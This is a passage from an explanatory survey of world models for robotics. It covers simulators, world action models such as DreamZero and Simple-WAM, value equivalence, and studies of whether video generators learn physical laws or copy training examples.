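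Huang and colleagues blame the combination of semantic latents with noise removal, which did too little to make the model use the actions. The size of the latents may also have contributed. Each frame was 262,144 numbers in the V-JEPA 2.1 format and 4,096 in the image format, while each action was only 10, so the action's effect may have been a tiny part of what the model had to predict.

I think the defenders' answer rebuts the claim that abstract states can't support planning. But the DROID result came from LeCun's own collaborators, who used the full JEPA method, and there too the prediction loss fell while the model lost track of the robot. Low prediction error in a learned space is therefore poor evidence that a model is useful for planning, at least until someone checks that different actions lead to different predictions.

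### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classifies models by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, and World Labs puts Genie 3 in this group along with a model of its own. A simulator outputs the state of the world, such as the position, shape and velocity of each object, in a form that programs can compute with. A planner outputs actions. World Labs uses "planner" for anything that chooses actions, including a policy, so the term covers more than the search procedures described above.

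World Labs argues that the simulator matters most because the other two outputs can be derived from it. A program that has the full state can draw the scene from any angle and compute what a push would do. A renderer has no such state, so a city it generates may look flawless from the air but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets.

For the block and the two pushes, the planner could read the final distance from the mark directly from the simulator's state, but someone has to find the right friction coefficient first. World Labs acknowledges that three-dimensional data with physical properties attached is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and that scenes mixing rigid objects, cloth and liquids take orders of magnitude more computation to simulate than scenes with one kind of material. Generated geometry can also look right but have the wrong scale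 or surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the simulated physics nonsensical.

World Labs' generator, Marble, turns text, images or video into a 3D environment. It produces Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint, and collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine can use. A collision mesh records where a tabletop is, but not how slippery it is. World Labs expects that one model will eventually render, simulate and plan. Its next model, Atlas, which the company's *Research & Insights* page lists as a November 2026 release, generates and reconstructs 3D worlds.

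### Rebuilding a real task in simulation

World Labs put its argument into practice after the robotics company SceniX joined it in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how engineers record one physical task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, and build a simulation of it. They check the simulation by running the same sequence of actions in it and on the real robot and comparing how the objects move. Then they vary the lighting, clutter, camera position, physics and starting positions to produce thousands of versions of the task for training and testing policies.

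Unlike video, a simulator provides the exact position of every object and every contact force, so training can identify precisely what a policy did wrong and replay the same moment with a different action. World Labs trained policies this way with no real training data and ran them on several kinds of robot. Five of the policies, including one that threads a power cord around a refrigerator and one that moves test tubes, worked for an hour without failure or human help.

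This is impressive, especially for cables, which are hard to simulate. But the company chose the tasks, and an hour isn't long enough to establish a low failure rate. If a robot made one attempt a minute, 60 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. The claim of "no real training data" also needs qualification, because the process begins with recordings of the real task, including demonstrations. Each new task needs its own reconstruction, so the result is a set of good simulators for particular tasks. It will matter a great deal how cheaply World Labs can build the next one.

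### Learned motion in three dimensions

A simulator can represent geometry explicitly and still learn its physics. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents the 3D World Simulator, in which a network learns how 3D shapes move. Depth cameras produce a cloud of coloured points covering the workspace, and touch sensors on the grippers add more. An encoder sorts the points into a grid of small boxes, called voxels, and compresses them into a coarser grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells with eight numbers each. The workspace measures 52 by 32 by 28 cm, so each cell is about one to two centimetres across.

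A second network takes the last five grids and the robot's action and predicts the next grid. A decoder then turns that grid back into fine particles, small coloured blobs that the software can draw from any camera. A voxel grid is easier to predict than a cloud of points because it always has the same cells, while a cloud has no fixed order and changes size from one moment to the next. Particles can sit anywhere, so they recover detail that the cells are too coarse to show. The model runs at 50 predictions per second on one graphics card.

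Wang, Chou and colleagues compared the 3D World Simulator with three video models and three particle models on six tasks, including folding cloth and threading a rope, over rollouts of 200 steps. They measured the distance from predicted points to the nearest real points, and from real points to the nearest predicted points. The 3D World Simulator scored 7.7 (lower is better), the best video model 10.4, and the best particle model 13.8. Explicit 3D structure wasn't sufficient, since all three particle models did worse than all three video models. The researchers attribute the particle models' errors to moments when one object hides another. Those models have to track individual points through time, which the 3D World Simulator's grid makes unnecessary. The measure compares overall shapes, so it can't show whether a particular point on a cloth went to the right place.

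On a larger dataset of 198 everyday objects, the 3D World Simulator predicted the shapes of unfamiliar objects with an error of 12.1 mm, compared with 13.4 mm for the best particle model. Its images of those objects were worse, but the particle models had an easier task there because they moved blobs already fitted to the object, while the 3D World Simulator generated the object's appearance from scratch.

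Because the motion is learned, the model shares some weaknesses with video generators. It needed about two hours of robot recordings for each of the six tasks. Everything outside the small workspace has to stay still or move in ways simple equations can describe. Wang and colleagues warn on the project page for their online demo that the cloth will look strange if a user pushes the arms somewhere the training data didn't cover. Three-dimensional structure keeps the views from different cameras consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly predict a corner push that nobody recorded.

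### A physics engine with a generated picture

The remaining option is to let equations determine what happens and use a generative model only to draw it, as NVIDIA's interactive Cosmos models can already do. According to *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), a team led by Fudan University professor Zhang Lihua released a similar system called Fysiverse in July 2026. A physics engine computes what will happen, and a generative model then shows what it looks like.

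Unlike a video generator in a rollout, the engine here computes the next state from its own numbers rather than from the picture, so a drawing error doesn't change where the block ends up. The error can still mislead a policy that acts on the picture, for instance if the generator draws the block's edge a centimetre away from where the engine has put it. The generator also can't correct the engine's physics, so if the engine has the wrong friction, the video will look realistic but show the block sliding incorrectly.

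Engineers can correct such settings by comparing the engine's predictions with measurements. Zhang's company, 飞捷科思, builds a differentiable physics engine, which computes how its result would change if an input changed slightly. If the engine assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.2 for the block that leaves the pusher at 0.9 metres per second, it predicts a slide of about 20.7 cm, but the camera shows a slide of 10.3 cm. The slide distance d is inversely proportional to μ, so its derivative with respect to μ is −d/μ, or about 1 cm less for each 0.01 added to μ. Dividing the gap of just over 10 cm by this slope gives a correction of 0.10, which raises the estimate of μ to 0.30. Repeating the step gives 0.375 and then almost exactly 0.40, the value that fits the measurement.

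With one unknown and one clean measurement, this takes three steps. Real scenes have many unknowns, and a single slide can't separate the effect of friction from that of an uneven table or a badly measured speed, so the robot needs more pushes. Contacts make it harder, because a tiny change in where a gripper touches an object can determine whether the object tips over, and a slope measured on one side of that change doesn't predict what happens on the other.

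Much of the work in explicit physics is done by engineers choosing equations, building shapes and tuning settings, and AI systems that write code could take over some of it. At the Genie 4 launch, Google's Tejas Kulkarni predicted hybrid world models in which Gemini writes code for Genie to use, which would be a step in that direction. A robot would still have to make measurements, because even perfect code for sliding blocks can't supply the friction of an untested table.

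## The case that robots need good short predictions, not an accurate simulator

A robot with a camera doesn't have to rely on any one prediction for long. Suppose the block slides only 90% as far as the world model predicts. The robot aims for the mark 20 cm away, and the block stops after 18 cm. If the robot takes a new picture and plans a second push for the remaining 2 cm, the block moves 1.8 cm and stops 2 mm from the mark. The model is no more accurate than before, but the second push starts from the block's true position and covers a shorter distance, so the error is smaller. Control engineers call this repeated observing and replanning model predictive control, and the JEPA planners described earlier work the same way.

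On this view, a model's forecasts of the next second or two could be good enough to act on even if its one-minute rollouts are useless, so long-run accuracy is the wrong test. The main evidence comes from world action models, which researchers usually compare with vision-language-action models. These are policies built on a network pretrained on images and text, and they output robot commands without predicting video.

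### How DreamZero gets actions from video

DreamZero is a world action model that NVIDIA published in February 2026. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split its job into two factors:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor is a video generator that continues the scene towards the goal in the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the commands that would move the robot from the current frame through the predicted ones. DreamZero does both in one network, which denoises the video and actions together.

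The first factor contains no action. The planners described earlier predict what would happen after a particular push, whereas DreamZero predicts what the camera would see if the task were going well and then finds commands to match. DreamZero still has to account for the physics, because the predicted video could show the same block moving to the same mark on a slippery table and a rough one, and the inverse dynamics would have to supply the right force for each.

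DreamZero is built on Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts video and robot commands in chunks of 1.6 seconds, which is 48 commands for a two-armed robot, and can draw on about the last six seconds of video. Once the robot has carried out a chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera frames, so errors in one chunk's video don't carry over to the next. This also removes the usual problem with teacher forcing, because DreamZero gets true past frames in use, as it did when NVIDIA trained it.

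Re-observation helps only if the model is fast enough to use the new picture. At first DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate each 1.6-second chunk. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds by running it on two NVIDIA data-centre chips, reusing intermediate results and removing the noise in a single step. The robot follows its latest chunk while the network computes the next.

Using one step instead of four reduced average progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%. Extra training, in which the model practised predicting clean actions from very noisy video, raised it to 74%. Smaller models may make the hardware less of an obstacle. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy that controls a robot from an on-board computer at 15 Hz.

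### What DreamZero could do

Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of people remotely operating a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They trained DreamZero on these recordings and tested it in other places with other objects. They compared it with two vision-language-action models, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They used two versions of each, one with no earlier robot training and one with thousands of hours of it, and trained all four on the same 500 hours as DreamZero.

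Each model made 80 attempts at ten kinds of task that appeared in the recordings, and 80 at ten that did not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Attempts were scored on task progress, with credit for partly finished work. On the familiar tasks, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best competitor 27.4%. On the new tasks, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. Competitors without earlier robot training scored close to zero on both. The pretrained ones often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit.

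The advantage was smaller on a one-armed robot trained on the DROID recordings. On 20 tasks with verbs that don't appear in DROID, DreamZero reached 49% progress, against 33% and 31% for its rivals. With two attempts per task, it fully completed 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), while its rivals completed 3 (7.5%) and 5 (12.5%). So the headline claim of twice the progress holds for one robot, and most attempts at new tasks still failed.

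DreamZero also learned from video of other bodies. Ye and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of a different robot, and 12 minutes of people, doing nine of the new tasks. They trained DreamZero on the video alone, without commands. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot video and to 54.3% with the human video. The standard errors of these averages are between 8 and 10 points, so if the errors are independent, each gain is only about 1.2 to 1.4 times its standard error. The result is promising but far from settled. It matters because video of people is far more plentiful than video of robots.

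In a shorter training run on easy pick-and-place tasks, the version with a 14-billion-parameter backbone averaged 50% progress and the version with a 5-billion-parameter backbone averaged 21%. The smaller one did worse because it more often predicted impossible events, which the robot then acted on. Vision-language-action models of both sizes scored zero. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Ye and colleagues say scaling laws for these models remain to be worked out.

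They also found that most of DreamZero's failures came from the video, because the arm carried out whatever the predicted frames showed, mistakes included. They conclude that better video generators should directly produce better robots. But Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Images* that a model can generate plausible futures and still fail to act well in a new place. They blame this on most systems treating commands as a separate kind of data attached to the video. Their own model draws each command into the video as coloured blobs marking the gripper's position and orientation, seen from several cameras, so choosing an action becomes part of generating the video. It had the highest success rates in their tests without task-specific training. The two findings are compatible, since a good forecast only helps if the network that chooses the commands can use it.

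### Praxis-1 and learning the commands by trial and error

Other companies have taken the same approach. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes how the company derives commands for its NEO humanoid from generated video. Runway announced its first world action model in September 2026 and released the weights in November. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8% for a 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy and 28.0% for π0.5. Praxis-1's lead over FLUX could be chance, but its 18-point lead over π0.5 is too large for that.

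Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) also tested whether ordinary video can replace scarce robot recordings. The policy placed objects an average of 16.1 cm from the target after pretraining on web video and further training on robot data, and 16.0 cm after pretraining on video of remotely operated robots. Web video was evidently just as useful, but a test with misses this large provides little evidence about fine physics.

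All these systems still need some recordings that pair video with commands. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove that requirement with a system called Mirror. They trained a Cosmos 3 generator on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video to predict what an expert player would see next. A second network, the video-to-action model, started with random weights and had to infer the keys and mouse movements that would produce the predicted video.

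The agent tries the commands it guessed in the game, with some random noise added. Even if the result looks nothing like the plan, it is a correct example of which commands lead to which change, so the network trains on it. The generator then makes a new plan from the frame the agent actually reached, which keeps errors from accumulating. When the agent gets stuck, for instance because it has never mined a block, the generator keeps generating the same next frame until the noise produces the right command. The network trains on that attempt, and the agent gets further next time.

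BASALT is a set of loosely specified Minecraft tasks, such as building a beautiful waterfall. After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed every competing method on these tasks that didn't use hand-written rules. It was also the first system to obtain an iron pickaxe without rewards or recorded expert commands. The pickaxe result strongly supports the use of short forecasts, because obtaining one takes many steps and Mirror plans only a little way ahead at a time.

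### Does the robot have to generate the future at all?

Video prediction might help a world action model in two ways. Training the network to predict video could improve what it learns about how scenes change, and generating a forecast while the robot is working could guide its next move. If only the training helps, the robot can skip the forecast.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model, built on the same 5-billion-parameter backbone, to separate the effect of training on video prediction from the effect of generating video in use. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, a version that trained on video prediction but generated no video in use succeeded in 91.8% of attempts. Two versions that generated video of the future succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, and a version never trained on video prediction succeeded in 83.8%. On a real towel-folding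 task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of video prediction may lie in training.

Their simulated tests closely resembled the training data. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison under harder conditions, again with a 5-billion-parameter backbone. On LIBERO, a set of simulated one-arm tasks, the version that generated the future scored 97.8% and the version that didn't scored 96.9%. The gap grew when the researchers changed the cameras, lighting or layout, cut the number of demonstrations, or held tasks back from training. It was widest when the models had seen video of a new task but no commands for it.

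Zhou and colleagues then asked how much of the future the model has to generate. They ran the video network once, on pure noise, and gave the result to the part that chooses actions. This recovered nearly all the benefit, and nine more rounds of noise removal added less than two points. Their own model, Simple-WAM, uses this single pass and spends half its video training on pure noise. The table gives success rates in percent.

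| Test | No future | Future generated in full | One pass over noise (Simple-WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 53.8 | 67.7 | 79.5 |
| 5 demonstrations per task | 78.2 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 88.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| New tasks, no data | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| New tasks, video without commands | 5.9 | 69.9 | 73.6 |

The pattern held on a real two-armed robot. After seeing video of a new task, Simple-WAM succeeded in 87.8% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the version without forecasts. *GlanceWAM* (2026) also found that forecasts help at run time, with a gain of 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks, although it generates them only occasionally and in parallel with control.

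The training loss described earlier suggests why one pass could be enough. When the input is pure noise n, it contains no information about the true clip z, so the best possible output is n minus the average of all the futures that fit the past. To get that first step right, the network has to work out roughly where things are heading. Later steps turn the average into one sharp video, with textures and reflections that the arm doesn't need. If this explanation is right, the rough forecast from the first step is what helps the robot.

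However, π0.5, which generates no video, scored 84.4% on the test with changed cameras and lighting, ahead of Simple-WAM's 79.5%. It was trained on far more robot data, so forecasting may partly make up for scarce robot data. On new tasks, π0.5 scored only 9.4%. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings might change with larger backbones or more robot pretraining.

### Good enough to choose correctly

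The theoretical version of this position is value equivalence, a concept from reinforcement learning. Let r be the reward for a step, s′ the state that follows, v(s′) a score for how well things should go from there, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of scoring functions v, if

E_model[r + γ·v(s′)] = E_world[r + γ·v(s′)]

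from every state, for every policy and every v in those sets. The model may get anything else wrong. A planner that only has to pick the best action needs even less than this, because it is enough for the model to put the candidates in the right order.

In the example of the two pushes, the centre push leaves the block 2 cm from the mark and the corner push leaves it 5 cm away. Suppose model A predicts 6 cm and 9 cm, while model B predicts 4 cm and 3 cm. Model A is off by 4 cm on both pushes and model B by only 2 cm. But a planner using A would correctly choose the centre push, while one using B would choose the corner push and leave the block 3 cm farther from the mark. A could also get the block's colour, the shadows and the path of the slide wrong without affecting the choice. Neither model is value equivalent in the strict sense, which would require predictions of 2 cm and 5 cm, but A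 is good enough for this decision.

Value equivalence holds only for the chosen set. If the task changes, and the block now has to end up square to the table's edge, A's ranking may be worthless because nothing required A to predict the rotation correctly. Larger sets require more of the model. If v can be any function, including one that equals 1 for a single outcome and 0 for every other, the model must give each outcome its true probability after every action that some policy in the set might take. A model that is value equivalent for every policy and function is therefore an accurate simulator. The argument for short, rough predictions works best for a robot with known tasks, and it doesn't show that rough predictions would be enough for a general-purpose simulator.

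### Where looking again doesn't help

A new picture corrects the robot's estimate of the scene, but it can't undo what has already happened. If a bad push sends a cup over the edge of a table 75 cm high, the cup hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. DreamZero could make two more predictions in that time, both starting from an accurate picture of a falling cup, but the robot needed a correct prediction before it pushed. The same goes for pouring, cutting, gluing and anything involving a person's hand. Precision is a related problem. Ye and colleagues say DreamZero struggles with tasks that need accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

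Short forecasts also can't compare plans whose differences show up late. Suppose a robot packing a box can start with either the tins or the eggs. Both plans look fine for the first few seconds, but if the robot starts with the eggs, the tins go on top of them a minute later. Defenders of short forecasts can reply that a video generator trained on people packing boxes will start with the tins because people do, and Mirror's pickaxe shows that foresight learned from people can achieve a lot. It helps less in new situations where nobody has recorded the right order. Ye and colleagues expect that long tasks will need either a separate planner or a much longer memory.

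Finally, a world action model offers the robot no safe place to practise. Mirror learned by making noisy mistakes in a game, where failure costs nothing, but a real arm making the same mistakes would break things. A simulator would solve this if it could show the result of any action the robot tried. Ryu and colleagues point out that the two ways of dividing the problem describe the same joint distribution:

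p(next frame | past, task) × p(action | past, next frame) = p(next frame | past, action) × p(action | past, task)

The left side is a video planner with a video-to-action model, and the right side is a world model with a policy. Dividing a world action model's joint probability by the policy gives a simulator only for actions the policy might take. Where the policy's probability of an action is zero, so is the joint probability, and the division gives 0/0. If the policy would never push the block at its corner, the joint predictions of video and action contain no information about what a corner push would do. Those are exactly the actions a robot should try in simulation first. Runway still tests robot policies in a separate world model built for the purpose.

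## Do video models learn laws of motion or copy similar examples?

Defenders of scaling expect a video generator to learn rules, such as how friction works, and apply them to pushes nobody recorded. A model that copies would show a pushed block stopping where it stopped in the most similar recorded push. Both kinds of model could give the same result on familiar pushes, so telling them apart requires tests on unfamiliar ones. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* and concluded that their video models copied. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found that theirs reproduced laws of motion, including one that the training videos barely showed.

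### Balls in a simulator

Kang and colleagues made training videos with a simple 2D physics simulator. One set showed a coloured ball moving at constant speed, another showed two balls colliding without losing energy, and a third showed a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving, and generated the other 29. Software then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the simulator's.

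The models followed Sora's design and had 22.5 million, 89.5 million or 310 million parameters. Kang and colleagues trained them on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Apart from the network that compresses the video, every model started from random weights, so the simulated clips were its only source of information about motion.

The training balls had speeds between 1 and 4 units and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. On new videos from the same ranges, the models became nearly perfect as model and dataset size increased. For a ball at constant speed, the average speed error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The measuring software had an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos.

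Outside those ranges, larger models and more data did not consistently reduce the error. The test balls moved at up to 0.8 units or at 4.5 to 6, or were smaller or larger than any in training. The largest model trained on the most data had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error on familiar balls. The error of the model with 89.5 million parameters went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the training data grew a hundredfold. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

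The third result was more encouraging. Kang and colleagues switched to a simulator in which objects fall and hit one another. Each video showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible sets. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets, with 100,000 videos of each, and tested them on ten held-out sets. Ten people judged whether each generated video was physically possible. The share they judged impossible fell from 67% with 6 training sets to 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on 60 sets had a share of 24%, so model size mattered too.

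This test increased the number of videos along with the number of sets, so it can't show which of the two helped. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors using image generators in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Models trained on many combinations of properties such as colour and shape, with few images of each, did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. This supports Kang and colleagues' view that variety matters more than volume, though experiments on still images don't test dynamics.

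### Signs of copying

A large error could have many causes, so Kang and colleagues tested for copying directly. They trained a model on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, then showed it balls with speeds in between. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges, although no force acted on it. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the ranges, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Similarly, in collisions, errors were small for untrained pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for pairs outside the range those examples covered.

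In another test, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls and tested it on slow ones. When every training ball moved from left to right, the slow ball kept its direction but went too fast. When the training set also contained mirror images, the slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames, which violates the law of inertia. The researchers suggest that the model was matching the slow ball to the nearest training example, which was sometimes a mirrored one, and call this "case-based" generalization.

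Kang and colleagues then tested which properties determine what counts as near. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape to match its training examples, turning blue balls into squares and red squares into balls immediately after the opening frames. By putting other pairs of properties in conflict, they found that colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

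They attribute this to the loss, which gives the most weight to whatever changes the most pixels, as in the earlier example of lighting and a misplaced block. Giving a ball the wrong colour changes every pixel in it, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the squares with rings, so that a change of shape altered many more pixels. The model then no longer always kept the colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring.

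Velocity's low rank matters for planning. A model trained on fast blue balls and slow red ones made slow blue balls move much too fast. If a robot's recordings showed hard pushes mostly on blue blocks, a model might likewise overestimate how far a gently pushed blue block slides. When speed and size conflicted, however, the models mostly preserved both, with slight drift at the extremes.

### A lamp in an earthquake

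Li and colleagues started from six large pretrained video generators, including Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and a Cosmos 3 model. They adapted each one to a single situation, in which an earthquake shakes a ceiling with a lamp hanging from it. The lamp's angle from the vertical, θ, follows

θ″ + 2ζω·θ′ + ω²·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ

where primes mark rates of change over time, u is the horizontal position of the ceiling, L is the pendulum's effective length, ω² = g/L, and ζ = 0.005 is a small damping term. The right-hand side is the push that the moving ceiling gives the lamp.

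The researchers split the behaviour that follows from this equation into three tiers, each requiring a more complete model than the one before:

- **Resonance.** For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the lamp responds most strongly when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency.
- **Arc.** The rod is rigid, so a lamp that swings sideways by x must also rise, by about x²/(2D), where D is its distance from the pivot.
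- **Softening.** At large angles, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly than a simple spring would. Large swings therefore take longer, and a 60° swing lasts 7.1% longer than a 10° one.

Li and colleagues froze the weights of six video generators and trained small add-on modules on 5,206 simulated videos. The inputs were the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and numbers giving the ceiling's motion and the lamp's length. Training used the ordinary noise-removal loss, with no term for physics. Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards Wan, the most accurate, misplaced the lamp horizontally by an average of 18.7 mm in unseen cases, which is less than one pixel.

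All six models reproduced resonance. Five also reproduced the arc and the softening, while SANA did poorly on both. The softening result is surprising because most training swings were small. The nonlinear correction made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training, and most of it came from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°. Getting the softening wrong would therefore have added very little to the training loss.

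To measure softening, the researchers kept the ceiling still, so that no outside rhythm could set the period, and released the lamp from angles of up to 60°. They first showed each model two seconds of a true swing ending at the release point. For each of the five successful models, the period in 16 to 20 of the 20 large releases was closer to a real pendulum's than to that of a pendulum without softening. The models could have copied the period from the opening two seconds, but most of the softening remained when those seconds showed a fake swing whose period didn't depend on its size.

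The edited earthquakes are a stronger test of whether the models were replaying training videos. Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and halved, switched or stopped the shaking after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. Everything before the edit stayed the same, so a model that continued the earlier motion would be wrong afterwards. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of the 63 versions, four other models did so in 53 to 63, and SANA did so in 27. A planner also needs a model that follows such changes accurately, so that it can compare actions.

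The models also generalized somewhat beyond their training data. Training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. If Wan had copied the nearest training lamp, its swings would have matched a length 14% to 17% off. They matched a length within about 6% of the true one. In scenes with two or three hanging objects, Wan kept each swinging at its own period, although every training video had shown a single object.

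There were signs of copying here too. Every training video had the lamp's support in the centre of the picture. When Li and colleagues moved it 750 mm to one side, four of the six models shifted it back towards the centre, typically by 75 to 288 mm. In another test, of a block rocking on the floor, a Wan model got the timing roughly right, but the block lost only 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have. This failure is more worrying for robotics than a slightly wrong pendulum, because a robot's work consists largely of brief contacts.

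### Knowing a law, inferring the state and carrying it forward

Hunyuan, one of the six models, was second only to Wan in accuracy on the main test. But when Li and colleagues gave it a single picture of a lamp held out at 60° and asked for the next few seconds, the lamp stayed still in all 40 tests. When they gave it a two-second clip of real swinging that ended in the same position, the lamp swung, and its period grew with the size of the swing, as it should.

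The model could therefore reproduce the law but didn't apply it from a single frame. The equation of motion requires a starting angle and speed, but a picture shows only the angle, so the model has to assume that the lamp is at rest and about to fall. Every lamp in the training videos began by hanging straight down, so a lamp resting at 60° was unfamiliar. From 10° or 20°, all six models produced a swing in nearly every test. Only Wan reproduced the softening from a single picture, and only with three of the four sets of random starting noise.

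This makes Kang and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their models saw three frames, which was enough to determine the ball's speed. But a model that misread an unfamiliar speed as a familiar one would produce the same wrong video as one that hadn't learned that a moving ball keeps its speed, so the experiment doesn't show which error occurred. Benchmarks of general video models don't separate these errors either, because they mostly score a finished clip as a whole.

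Some evidence about whether video models represent the physical state of objects comes from the models' internal activity. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls through three pretrained generators. Using only a weighted sum of the internal activity, they recovered almost all the variation in the balls' starting positions and between 88% and 99% of the variation in their starting speeds. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) did the same for speed, momentum and the strength of gravity in simulated scenes. They also made some balls roll right that would otherwise have rolled left, by pushing the internal activity in the direction that corresponded to rolling right.

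The generators thus represent much of the physical state. However, both groups derived the network's input from a complete real clip, and the state is easier to infer from that than from one or a few opening frames. Kneifl and colleagues also point out that their method detects states but does not test whether the law connecting one state to the next holds. A network could represent a ball's speed perfectly at every moment and still change that speed without a physical cause.

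The third requirement is to carry the state forward. Li and colleagues' models generate 12 seconds of video as six two-second windows, and each new window starts from the last two seconds of the model's own output. The lamp's swing takes about a minute to die down, so its motion within a window depends mostly on its position and speed at the end of the previous window, and little on the shaking during the current one.

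To measure how much error the models inherited from their own previous frames, the researchers replaced those frames with true ones at every window. That removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Freezing the true history at its last frame left the models with the right picture but no motion, and their errors were about ten times larger. Delaying the true history by two frames, a twelfth of a second, made five of the six models do worse than they did with their own imperfect video. The average error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, faster than it would have if each window's mistakes had been independent.

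When Li and colleagues kept only part of each two seconds of new video before starting the next window, the model restarted more often, and the lamp's swing died away up to twice as fast with Wan. The softening appeared at every setting. Artificial damping in numerical solvers similarly depends on the length of the time step. A developer who shortens the windows so that a robot can react sooner could therefore change the physics without noticing. Li and colleagues used only teacher forcing, and methods that train a model on its own output over long rollouts address part of this problem.

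Compression limits what a window can contain. Five of the models store six compressed frames per second and followed shaking up to about three cycles per second, half that rate. SANA stores three compressed frames per second and lost track at about half the frequency that the others could follow. It also made about 2.5 times the error per window, even when it started from a true history.

### Why both studies can be right

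The two studies differ in how far they went beyond the training data. Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above the training maximum. In the lamp study, the training data included some large swings, though few, so learning the softening wasn't extrapolation in the same sense. The unfamiliar lengths were about 15% outside the training range, but because a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, the periods were only 7% or 8% outside.

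Sethi and colleagues' experiments with image generators suggest that both results could depend on how far each test went beyond the training data. They trained models from scratch to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and then asked for larger ones. Every model succeeded up to a radius of 24, 20% beyond the training range, and failed from 27 onwards. Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 didn't change the limit by more than chance. If video models behave similarly, they would handle a lamp slightly longer than any in training but fail on a ball moving 50% faster than any in training.

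Li and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by training two models on the same lamp videos without a pretrained generator. Both had about half Wan's error on familiar cases, and both reproduced the softening after a two-second history. But their swings went beyond the range of training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 checks, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the scene contained three objects, they merged them into one in the middle of the picture, where the training lamp had always been. Pretraining on varied video evidently taught Wan something that 5,206 clips of a single lamp couldn't, and the low error on familiar cases didn't reveal this difference.

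Other evidence shows that pretraining alone isn't enough. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator pretrained on internet video, on balls moving at constant speed. Its error outside the training range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. Its error was also higher within the training range, at 0.051 against 0.014, so the fine-tuning may simply have gone badly. *PISA Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained video model on objects dropped from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at 1 to 3 metres from the camera. The model was less accurate outside those ranges.

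Li and colleagues froze their models' original weights and trained only small additions, which may explain part of the gap. The models could keep most of what they had learned from other video. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compares the method with retraining the whole network.

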